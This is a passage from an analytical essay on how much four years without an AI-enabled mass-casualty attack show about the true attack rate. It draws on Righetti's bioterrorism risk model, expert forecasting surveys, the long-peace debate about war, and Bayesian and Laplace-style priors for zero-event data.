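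Running tests faster can replace testing many copies. Butler and Finelli give a theoretical case in which a program receives one input a month in normal operation but a tester can run one every tenth of a second, which cuts the expected testing time from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Mass-casualty attacks cannot be tested this way, because nobody can ethically stage real ones to see how many succeed.

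Attempts can be simulated, but this adds uncertainty about the test itself. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that engineers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the test equipment and the judgement of which answers were correct. A company could similarly repeat Tech Against Terrorism's test with millions of prompts and still not know how often the answers would turn a failed attempt into a successful one.

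### Attempts as trials

The equivalent of a mile driven is a serious attempt, in which someone who wants to kill on this scale works towards it for some time with an AI system to help. The AI system can make the difference between failure and success only in such an attempt.

We can therefore split the worldwide rate differently, into the number of attempts per year and the chance that each succeeds. Like the split by users, this one multiplies back to a yearly rate, but both of its factors have a clear meaning and we can look for evidence about each separately. Police files and databases of past plots provide evidence about the number of attempts, and laboratory trials provide evidence about whether people with AI do better than people without it. It is much harder to think of evidence about the yearly danger from an average ChatGPT user that isn't really evidence about one of these two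 factors.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has made the most detailed public attempt to do this for biological attacks. His paper *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a group of at most five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately starts an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years, which is the threshold used here for the running case. His model excludes larger groups and attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person, so his figures are something like a minimum for biological attacks as a whole.

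He counts an attempt as serious if it involves at least a month of effort, but serious attempts still vary a great deal. He estimates that of those who put in a month, 32 per cent would carry on for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. He bases these figures on past bomb plots and a survey, and uses how long people stick to diets and keep gym memberships as a rough check. Among science graduates, most of the expected successes come from people who keep going for at least a year, so even ten abandoned attempts may be weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

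### From capable people to epidemics

The model divides everyone who could afford to try into three groups by education. Righetti estimates what share of each group could do the laboratory work, what share of those would also overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, and how many people per million would make an attempt each year. He then compares the present with a future in which AI systems can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The table shows his central values, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them.

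| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In four of his tables, Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped. This must be a slip, since he uses the percentages as success rates in his calculation.

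In the baseline, 20 per cent of the 150,000 biologists could do the laboratory work and 67 per cent of those would get past the other obstacles, which leaves about 20,000 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 capable attempts a year. The same calculation for the other two groups adds 0.002, bringing the total to about 0.008 a year, or one capable attempt about every 120 years. Righetti gives each capable attempt a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, based on rough estimates of whether a suitable pathogen is known, whether the attacker would choose it, and whether it would spread. The chance of an epidemic is therefore about 0.16 per cent a year.

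In the AI scenario, the same multiplication gives 0.057 capable attempts a year, or one every 17 or 18 years, and a yearly risk of 1.1 per cent. Biologists account for most of the baseline risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI coaching, science and engineering graduates account for about 60 per cent of the risk, because their chance of success rises elevenfold while the biologists' doubles, and there are more than 100 times as many graduates as biologists.

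Righetti's published results differ slightly from these because he gave each input a range and ran 100,000 simulations. In the baseline, he estimates 89,000 capable people and a risk of 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4. In the AI scenario, he estimates 981,000 capable people and a risk of 1.05 per cent a year, with a range from 0.15 to 12.75. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range for the higher figure of about 1,000 to 305,000.

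Only the increase, about 0.9 percentage points a year or one epidemic in 110 years, would count as AI-enabled. Righetti's estimate also assumes that AI systems reach two specified levels of ability and that nobody takes further precautions. The first level is reached when a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task. The second is reached when a panel of security experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If AI also helped to discover new pathogens, he puts the yearly risk at 1.3 per cent and the expected deaths at 52,000, mainly because the epidemics would be deadlier.

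Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1 per cent a year for the baseline and 0.6 per cent for the AI scenario, where estimates ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 per cent. Their estimates differ from Righetti's partly because they assumed fewer capable people. The median expert thought AI coaching would raise the number to 350,000, just over a third of Righetti's figure.

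The rough agreement offers limited reassurance because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and seen his numbers before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Some of their individual ranges also did not overlap. Readers may also see the lower pair of figures presented as his own conclusion, because *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, GovAI's summary page for the report, says that the risk might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

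The weakest input is the number of people who would try. Righetti has good data on how many people hold a biology doctorate, and trials could show how many graduates can do the laboratory work with AI. But he had to estimate the rate of attempts from other rare events. Past plots that might have involved an epidemic agent if the plotters could have obtained one suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Publicly known plots to assassinate American presidents, which he considers a possible guide to how often people would attempt to cause an epidemic, suggest about 0.1 per million people. Some answers in his survey were 1,000 times higher than that, and he suspects those respondents misread the question.

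His value for graduates, 0.03, lies between the two historical figures, and he gives it a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The median superforecaster's value was about three times higher. Because the inputs are multiplied, if all three attempt rates were off by a factor of ten, the final risk would be too. Governments may know more, because public databases miss plots that the police never announce.

The inputs can also influence each other. If people hear that AI makes such an attack easier, more of them may try. Righetti allows for this by doubling the attempt rate for the two less expert groups. He also varied the inputs for graduates alone. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate, to one per million, but they exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

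### How few attempts there have been

We can use the same inputs to estimate how many serious attempts there have been. Righetti applies his attempt rates only to people capable of succeeding. If the rates held for everyone in each group, the 220 million people with the means to try would make about 2.6 serious attempts a year, or roughly ten in the four years since ChatGPT's release. This figure is crude, but it measures exposure better than two billion user-years does, and it is smaller by a factor of 200 million.

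For a count based on records, we can use the database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots kept at the University of Maryland. Righetti reports that it contains 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. None of them caused an epidemic. If all 13 had the same chance p of success, the upper bound on p follows from the exact formula for separate trials:

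$$(1-p)^{13} = 0.05$$

The 13th root of 0.05 is about 0.794, so p is about 21 per cent. The absence of an epidemic in these cases is therefore compatible with one attempt in five succeeding.

Dividing the model's baseline risk of 0.16 per cent a year by 2.6 attempts a year gives a chance of success of about 0.06 per cent per attempt. In the AI scenario there are about 5.2 attempts a year, and each has about a 0.2 per cent chance of success. Thirteen failures are too few to distinguish between these figures, or between either of them and a figure 50 times as high. Lowering the upper bound to 0.2 per cent would take about 1,500 failed attempts.

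The bound also depends on what counts as a pursuit. Elsewhere in the same report, Righetti cites 130 attempts to obtain biological agents, 26 of them successful, from the same database, presumably using a broader definition. With 130 trials, the bound on the chance of causing an epidemic falls to 2.3 per cent. Individuals acting alone made 48 of those attempts, and counting only those gives a bound of 6 per cent. These bounds differ by up to a factor of nine, although they are all based on the same history of zero epidemics.

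A more basic problem is that hardly any of these people were trying to start an epidemic. Righetti notes that the few terrorists known to have sought biological weapons for mass murder concentrated on agents that do not spread from person to person. Even if they had succeeded, they could not have caused an epidemic, so their failures are poor evidence about someone who sets out to cause one.

Rose Hadshar, who compiled case studies for Righetti, found about two cases of science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent if they had been able to. If we treat those two as the relevant trials, the upper bound on the chance of success is 78 per cent. But they aren't evidence about attempts with a capable AI system. The public record may contain no such attempts, and with no trials the upper bound is 100 per cent.

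## How many silent years would rule out the rates that matter

The four years without an attack since ChatGPT's release rule out rates above 0.75 attacks a year, but hardly anyone who worries about AI-enabled attacks expects them that often. Most forecasters who have estimated the chance of a disaster this size put it between 0.1 and 5 per cent a year. Ruling out a rate of 1.5 per cent a year would take 200 years without an attack, and ruling out 0.3 per cent would take 1,000.

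### What forecasters expect

The figures of 1.5 and 0.3 per cent come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey published in 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

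The institute then asked how the answer would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a specified ability by early 2026. In one, an AI system did as well as the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the median expert's estimate of the risk rose to 1.5 per cent. Some other scenarios had about the same effect. The generalists gave similar answers, which is a little surprising. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally predicted lower biological risks than the experts did.

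Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model, they found by April 2025 that it already had. The experts may not now put the risk at 1.5 per cent, because someone who thinks a test is very hard will take an early pass as a sign that AI has advanced quickly in other ways too. If the test turns out to be easier than it looked, they may lower the forecast again.

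The experts also thought that safeguards would make a large difference. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to do a difficult piece of laboratory work, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against users who try to get round the safety rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

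None of these figures exactly measures the rate of AI-enabled attacks. In a later survey, the institute defined "human-caused" to include accidental releases, and if the experts in 2025 understood the term that way, the rate of deliberate attacks must be lower. The baseline of 0.3 per cent also includes epidemics in which AI plays no part, so only the increase of 1.2 percentage points could count as AI-enabled. But the question leaves out attacks that kill without starting an epidemic. For biological attacks alone, 1.5 per cent is therefore on the high side. Using it makes the absence of attacks look more informative, because higher rates take fewer silent years to rule out.

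The later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, accompanied a randomised trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. Of those with only internet access, 6.6 per cent completed all three, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before the results came in, 77 superforecasters and experts had given median forecasts of 12 per cent for the internet-only group and 27 per cent for the group with AI models.

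The same people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least a trillion dollars of damage. Their median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more. It would take 300 years without such an outbreak to rule out a risk of 1 per cent a year, and 60,000 years to rule out 0.005 per cent.

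Three months later, 65 of them answered again, having seen the results of the trial and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. If half of the novices in a repeat of the trial succeeded, their median forecast would rise to 1.3 per cent, close to the higher figure from 2025.

The highest numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI experts conducted in three rounds in late 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent even with efforts to reduce the risk, and at more than 20 per cent without them. Spread evenly over five years, 12 per cent is about 2.6 per cent a year and 20 per cent is about 4.5.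 Ruling out these rates would take roughly 115 and 67 silent years, respectively.

These numbers should be treated with caution, partly because the experts' category included cyberattacks and could count 100 billion dollars of losses as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 85 per cent. Either the risks overlap a great deal, or the experts judged each one without considering what their answers implied together.

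### From rates to years

The rule of three also works in reverse. The silence needed to bring the upper bound down to a given rate λ is

$$T = \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The table applies this to a range of rates. It treats a yearly probability of 1.5 per cent as a rate of 0.015 a year, which is accurate to within 1 per cent.

| Attacks a year | Where the rate comes from | Silent years needed to exclude it | Chance of four silent years | Chance of at least one attack in ten years |
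|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illustration | 3 | 1.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | Illustration | 30 | 67% | 63% |
| 0.015 | Forecasting Research Institute, AI matches virologists | 200 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.01 | Righetti, AI coaching | 300 | 96% | 10% |
| 0.003 | Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | 1,000 | 98.8% | 3% |
| 0.002 | Parry and colleagues, after the trial | 1,500 | 99.2% | 2% |

So far we can exclude only the first of these rates. If there are still no attacks, we will be able to exclude one attack a decade in late 2052, 1.5 per cent a year in 2222 and 0.3 per cent a year in 3022. No rate that depends on AI will stay the same until 2052, let alone 3022. The dates show how little evidence each year without an attack adds, and waiting for them would be a poor plan.

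The fourth column shows why both sides of the argument can feel that events have proved them right, since both would have correctly predicted four years without an attack. Someone who believed in 2022 that the rate was 1.5 per cent a year should have been 94 per cent sure of that outcome, and someone who believed it was 0.3 per cent should have been 98.8 per cent sure.

Even a longer record sets only a weak upper bound on the rate of attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is too little data on harm from AI to test most models of the risk. It correctly makes an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound. But even if we count from 1945 and assume that nothing relevant has changed since, 81 years without a terrorist epidemic that killed 100,000 people give a bound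 of 3.7 per cent a year. That is more than twice the experts' higher figure, and for nearly all of those years no would-be attacker had an AI system to help.

### What a short record could have shown

Before reading anything into a negative result, statisticians ask whether the test could have produced a positive one. They call this its power. Here it means the chance that an observation period would contain at least one attack if a given rate were the true one:

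$$\text{power} = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If the rate were 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of seeing at least one attack in four years would be 6 per cent, so four years without one are weak evidence against that rate. This chance, called the power, would rise to 14 per cent over ten years. It would reach 50 per cent after 46 years in total, in about 2069. Researchers planning a clinical trial commonly aim for a power of 80 per cent, which would take 107 years.

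Strictly speaking, these figures compare a rate of 1.5 per cent with a rate of zero, where silence is certain. The real disagreement is more often between two rates that are both above zero, such as the experts' 1.5 and 0.3 per cent. To see how well the silence separates them, we divide its probability under the lower rate by its probability under the higher one. This is a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{e^{-0.003T}}{e^{-0.015T}} = e^{0.012T}$$

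After four years the ratio is 1.05, so the silence was only 5 per cent more probable under the lower rate. After ten years it is 1.13. To reach a ratio of 20, roughly as demanding as the usual 5 per cent cutoff, 0.012T must equal the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996, which makes T about 250 years. That is longer than the 200 years needed to tell 1.5 per cent from zero, because the two rates here are closer together.

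The same calculation shows how hard it would be to judge safeguards by their results. The experts thought that stronger controls would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent a year. If governments and companies introduced those controls, it would take about 350 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower figure over the higher one by 20 to 1. Until then, a government whose controls did nothing would have nearly the same record as one whose controls had cut the risk by two thirds.

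An attack would be far more informative than a quiet year. An attack is five times as likely in any given year at a rate of 1.5 per cent as at 0.3 per cent, so one attack now would favour the higher rate by nearly five to one. It would take 134 years without an attack to cancel that out. People who rely on the record alone will therefore move very slowly towards the lower rate, and an attack may then change their minds within a day.

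Other kinds of evidence arrive much faster. The forecasters who heard the results of Active Site's eight-week trial cut their median estimate of the risk by a third. Part of that drop may have come from seeing each other's forecasts, and a trial with novices does not establish what a trained biologist could do with AI. Still, the trial visibly affected their views, while four years without an attack could hardly have distinguished between the rates they were debating.

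### How much risk is acceptable

Forecasts are one way to decide which rates matter. Another is to ask how much harm a society will accept, then calculate how many years without an attack would show that the risk is below that level. Murray and colleagues point to civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but no regulator has set a comparable figure for AI-enabled attacks.

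Anterola and colleagues want AI companies to adopt common limits. For deliberate misuse, they propose limiting expected harm per year, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm that each success does. They count only the additional harm due to AI. For cyberattacks, they use one billion dollars a year as a reference point, a figure taken from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident.

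They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about 68 billion dollars a year of harm from cyberattacks, far above the reference point. They say they chose many of the inputs themselves, so the exact total deserves little trust. But almost three quarters of it comes from crimes such as phishing and email fraud, which are so common that a few years of crime statistics could show whether the estimate is badly wrong.

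For biological attacks, the same researchers found the evidence too thin to propose any number. We can still see what their cyber figure would imply. Righetti equates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year with about 100 billion dollars, so one billion dollars would be about 120 deaths. If each attack kills D people and society accepts L expected deaths a year, the acceptable rate is L/D. Putting this into T = 3/λ gives

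$$T = \frac{3D}{L}$$

The number of silent years needed is therefore proportional to the size of the attack. The table gives that number for three attack sizes and two limits. The second limit, 100 billion dollars or 12,000 deaths a year, is Righetti's interpretation of "severe" harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

| Deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year not excluded by four silent years | Silent years needed for a limit of 120 deaths a year | Silent years needed for a limit of 12,000 deaths a year |
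|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 75,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 1 million | 750,000 | 25,000 | 250 |

Four years without an attack are enough in only one case. If every attack killed exactly 10,000 people, those years would rule out an average of 12,000 or more deaths a year. If every attack killed 100,000, they would not rule out an average of up to 75,000 deaths a year, which is more than six times the higher limit of 12,000.

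The second column seems to make the danger grow with the size of the attack because the bound is 0.75 a year in every row. Larger attacks are almost certainly rarer, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of terrorism or the difficulty of carrying out such attacks. The record is least informative about the attacks that would do the most harm.

Averages from a quiet record can also mislead when a few very large events cause most of the deaths, as in war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) estimates that the true average death toll of a war is at least one and a half times the average of recorded wars. The worst possible war has probably not happened yet, so an average of past wars leaves it out.

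### The dispute over the long peace

Scholars of war have argued for years about how much can be inferred from a quiet period. Since the Second World War there have been fewer large wars between states than in the decades before it, a pattern known as the long peace. Some conclude that the world has become fundamentally more peaceful, while others think the pattern may just be luck.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested whether luck was enough to explain why large wars became less frequent after 1939. He used a list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

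He then simulated alternative histories in which nothing had changed in 1945. Each kept the real start dates of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the sizes on the list. In 62 per cent of these histories, there was a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, so luck can't be ruled out as an explanation for the real peace. A period as violent as 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars, was less common and appeared in 11 per cent.

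The figure of 62 per cent is high partly because the quiet period could come anywhere in the simulated history. The record has 24 large wars in 181 years, so we would expect 8.5 in 64 years. Under a Poisson model, the chance of five or fewer in a 64-year period chosen in advance is 15 per cent. Clauset was right to let the quiet period fall anywhere, because scholars noticed the long peace only after it had happened. We don't need to do the same for AI-enabled attacks if we count from ChatGPT's release, which would be a natural starting point whether or not attacks had followed.

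The answer also depends on which rate we treat as normal. Clauset draws his war sizes from the whole record, including the long peace. If the pre-1940 rate had continued, the chance of five or fewer large wars in the following 64 years would have been about 5 per cent, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance. This is somewhat stronger evidence of a change than the 62 per cent figure, though still far from decisive.

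Clauset also estimated how much longer the peace would have to last by extending the simulations beyond 2003. If large wars continued to begin once every 12.8 years, it would take about another 100 years for the real pattern to fall below 95 per cent of the simulated ones. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the first century, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They found no trend in the waiting times between the largest ones. For the past 500 years, where the data are better, large wars fit a Poisson process with a steady rate. In such a process, the chance of a large war next year is the same after 70 quiet years as after one. Old casualty figures are often little more than guesses, but Cirillo and Taleb report that their results would hold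 even if a third of the conflicts were missing.

Part of the dispute is about whether to adjust war deaths for population. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known advocate of the view that violence has declined, measures them relative to the world's population. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Dividing by world population also implies that if Canada's population doubled, we should expect more violence in a war in Yemen. The number of AI-enabled attacks per ChatGPT user is misleading for a similar reason. Pinker's measure is still reasonable for a different purpose, which is estimating how likely an average person is to die in a war.

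A better reply from those who believe in the decline is that they don't rely on the count alone. They can point to changes since 1945 that plausibly make war less likely. Different writers credit trade, democratic government, international institutions or nuclear weapons. If one of these did halve the rate of large wars, a statistical test could easily miss it, and it would be strange to wait a century for a significant result before deciding whether to keep the institutions that brought it about.

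Clauset accepts much of this. He writes that his results are compatible with real changes in the international system and only limit how large the effect on war can have been. The reply also has a weakness, since plausible causes for a quiet period are easy to find once it has begun. Before 1914, some writers argued that trade had made war between the great powers pointless. An explanation deserves more weight if there is evidence for it beyond the peace it is meant to explain, for example if democracies have also fought each other less often in violent periods.

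These researchers had 95 wars and nearly two centuries of data, yet they could not agree on whether the rate of large wars had halved. The record of AI-enabled attacks with more than 10,000 deaths covers four years and contains no events. Anyone who thinks that such attacks will remain very rare, or that they will soon become common, therefore has to do as Pinker did and argue from causes, such as how difficult the laboratory work is or how many people want to kill on that scale.

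## Bayesian updating from a low prior

People who argue from causes already had a view of the attack rate in 2022. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, can be used to work out how much four years without such an attack should change that view. Their prior is the probabilities they gave to possible rates in 2022, and their posterior is the probabilities they should give them now. For someone who started with a low prior, the two are almost identical.

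### Two rates compared

The rule is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose someone in 2022 thought the true annual rate was equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.3 per cent, the experts' two median forecasts. Four years without an attack are 0.95 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. This likelihood ratio reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 49 per cent. Someone who started out 80 per cent sure of the higher rate should still be 79 per cent sure.

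The same four years without an attack are strong evidence against a rate of one attack a year. At that rate, the chance of four years without an attack is 1.8 per cent, so the likelihood ratio of that rate to a rate of 0.3 per cent a year is about 0.019. Even odds between the two rates become 2 to 98. Someone who gave 90 per cent to the yearly rate and 10 per cent to the 0.3 per cent rate should now give the yearly rate only 14 per cent.

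### A prior as imaginary years

Few people have just two rates in mind. To spread a prior over all possible rates, statisticians often use the gamma distribution, which has the form

$$f(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The shape is a, and b is measured in years. Together they act like an imaginary record of a attacks in b years, so the mean rate is a/b. The years in b are called pseudo-years because nobody observed them.

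To update the prior, we multiply it by the probability of the silence, e^(−λT). The result is proportional to

$$\lambda^{a-1} e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$$

This is another gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b. The silent years simply join the pseudo-years, and the mean becomes

$$\frac{a}{b+T}$$

An attack would add one to a.

A gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and a mean of 1.5 per cent a year has a rate parameter, b, of 0.5/0.015, or 33.3 years. Four years without an attack lower the mean to 0.5/37.3, or 1.34 per cent. One attack in that time would have raised it to 1.5/37.3, or 4 per cent. If the prior has the same shape but a mean of 0.3 per cent, b is 167 years and four years without an attack lower the mean only to 0.293 per cent.

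The shape parameter expresses how confident the person is. With the same mean of 1.5 per cent but a shape of 5, the prior carries as much weight as 333 years of observation, and the posterior mean is 1.48 per cent. With a shape of 0.05, it carries as much weight as only 3.3 years, and the mean falls by more than half, to 0.68 per cent. Someone with this second prior believes that the rate is probably close to zero but has about a 4 per cent chance of being above one attack a decade, and the period without attacks has reduced that chance.

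### Priors meant to express ignorance

Many people are uncomfortable choosing a prior by judgement, and statisticians have long looked for a default prior that would have little influence on the result. The usual candidates give nearly the same answer when there is plenty of data, but noticeably different answers when no events have been observed.

The simplest default is a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. In gamma terms, a is 1 and b is 0. After four years without an attack, the posterior mean is 0.25 attacks a year, and 95 per cent of the probability lies below 0.75, the same bound the rule of three gives. Someone who held this prior could correctly say that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below that bound, but they would have had to believe in 2022 that a rate between 100 and 101 attacks a year was as plausible as one between zero and one.

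Another default comes from Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a prior that gives the same answer whether we describe the risk by its rate or by, say, the average wait between attacks. For a Poisson rate, his prior is proportional to 1/√λ, so a is 0.5 and b is again 0. The posterior mean is 0.125 attacks a year.

A third candidate, 1/λ, sets both a and b to zero. It assumes even less, but with no events the posterior isn't a valid probability distribution. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) objects that observing zero events should inform a model's estimate, or at least not make the model fail.

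| Prior | a | b | Mean after four silent years, attacks a year | 95% of the probability lies below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| Mean of 1.5% | 0.5 | 33.3 | 0.0134 | 0.051 |
| Mean of 0.3% | 0.5 | 167 | 0.0029 | 0.011 |

The uniform prior gives a posterior mean 17 times the experts' higher figure and 83 times their lower one. When b is zero, the posterior mean is a/4, where 4 is the number of years in the record and a is set by a convention for expressing ignorance. The Jeffreys prior has the same shape parameter as the two expert priors below it, so the whole gap between its posterior mean of 12.5 per cent and the higher expert prior's 1.34 per cent comes from the 33 pseudo-years in that expert prior.

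"Uninformative" is also an odd name for a prior that depends on how we describe the problem. R. A. Fisher objected in 1956 that uniform priors on different scales lead to different results, according to seminar slides by the statistician Agresti. If we treat all rates between zero and one attack a year as equally likely, there is a 1 per cent chance that attacks come less than once a century on average. If we instead treat all average waits between one and 1,000 years as equally likely, the chance is 90 per cent.

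Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior to the other defaults and show that it is one of only two common priors that agree with the rule of three. They also point out that the rule limits the average number of events, and the actual number varies around that average, so it is a mistake to use 3 as the upper limit for the number of events in a second period as long as the first. With a uniform prior, the chance of at most three attacks in the next four years is 93.75 per cent, slightly short of 95. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" instead.

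Going back to classical statistics doesn't obviously help. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable classical treatment of detectors that have counted nothing, concluded that the problem needs a prior, and then had to compare several priors.

### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

The best-known default is also one of the oldest. In the 1770s, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put a uniform prior on the chance of success in a single trial. If there have been S successes in N trials, the chance of success in the next one is

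$$\frac{S+1}{N+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure. If each of the four years since ChatGPT's release is a trial and an attack counts as a success, the rule gives a 1/6 chance, or 17 per cent, of an attack next year.

A trial need not last a year, and the estimate depends on the length we choose. If we treat all four years as one trial, the chance of an attack in the next four is 1/3. With yearly trials, we apply the rule four times, and the chance of another four years without an attack is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9, or 5/9, which leaves a 44 per cent chance of an attack. After N trials without an attack, the chance of another N without one is (N + 1)/(2N + 1).

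| Length of a trial | Silent trials so far | Chance of an attack in the next four years | Chance the rule gave in 2022 for the four years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| One year | 4 | 44% | 80% |
| One month | 48 | 49% | 98% |
| One day | 1,461 | 50% | 99.9% |

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains the discrepancy with a similar example about earthquakes. Each choice of time unit implies a different prior, as the last column shows. Someone who applied the rule in November 2022 with days as the unit would have been practically certain that an attack with more than 10,000 deaths would occur by now.

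Their remedy is to make the trials shorter and shorter until the answer stops changing. The chance of no attack in the next t years is then

$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-1} = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Littlewood and Strigini used the same formula for a program that has never failed. The result no longer depends on the unit of time, but it still gives a 20 per cent chance of an attack next year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula keeps Laplace's extra success, and that it does badly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have observed only a short one, which is the case here.

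Other critics blame the uniform prior. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule gives an unprecedented event a 50 per cent chance in the first period, and recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on comparable cases or common sense. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* adds that a uniform prior treats a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 as no more plausible than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare circumstances and hardly any succeed almost exactly 34.56 per cent of the time.

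Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to an event never happening, however long it has gone without occurring. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this by setting aside some probability for it from the start. Suppose we give a 50 per cent chance to such attacks being impossible and, as Laplace did, spread the rest evenly over every possible yearly chance of an attack. Four years without an attack have a probability of 1 if attacks are impossible and 1/5 otherwise, so the chance that attacks are impossible rises to 5/6. The chance of an attack next year is then the 1/6 chance that attacks are possible multiplied by Laplace's estimate of 1/6, or 2.8 per cent.

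Wagenmakers and two colleagues (2023) find in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that the predictions of such adjusted rules are closer to common sense. The 2.8 per cent figure is closer to the experts' figures than 17 per cent is. But the same calculation implies 83 per cent confidence, after only four years, that nobody can ever carry out such an attack, which few people who study the subject would accept.

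### Being candid

Winkler and colleagues concluded from such disagreements that no default prior is neutral when the count is zero. In their example of a contrast agent with no serious reactions in 167 patients, the upper 95 per cent limit ranged from just above zero to 1.8 per cent, depending on which common default prior was used. With only ten patients, the highest limit would have been 24 per cent. They also object that these priors put half their probability on a risk above 50 per cent, which no radiologist would have believed of a new contrast agent.

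They recommend being "candid" instead of "conservative", by putting what one knows into the prior and reporting the whole posterior. For separate trials, they use the beta distribution, which works much like the gamma. Its two numbers, a and b, stand for an imaginary record of a events in a + b trials, and after n uneventful trials the mean is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

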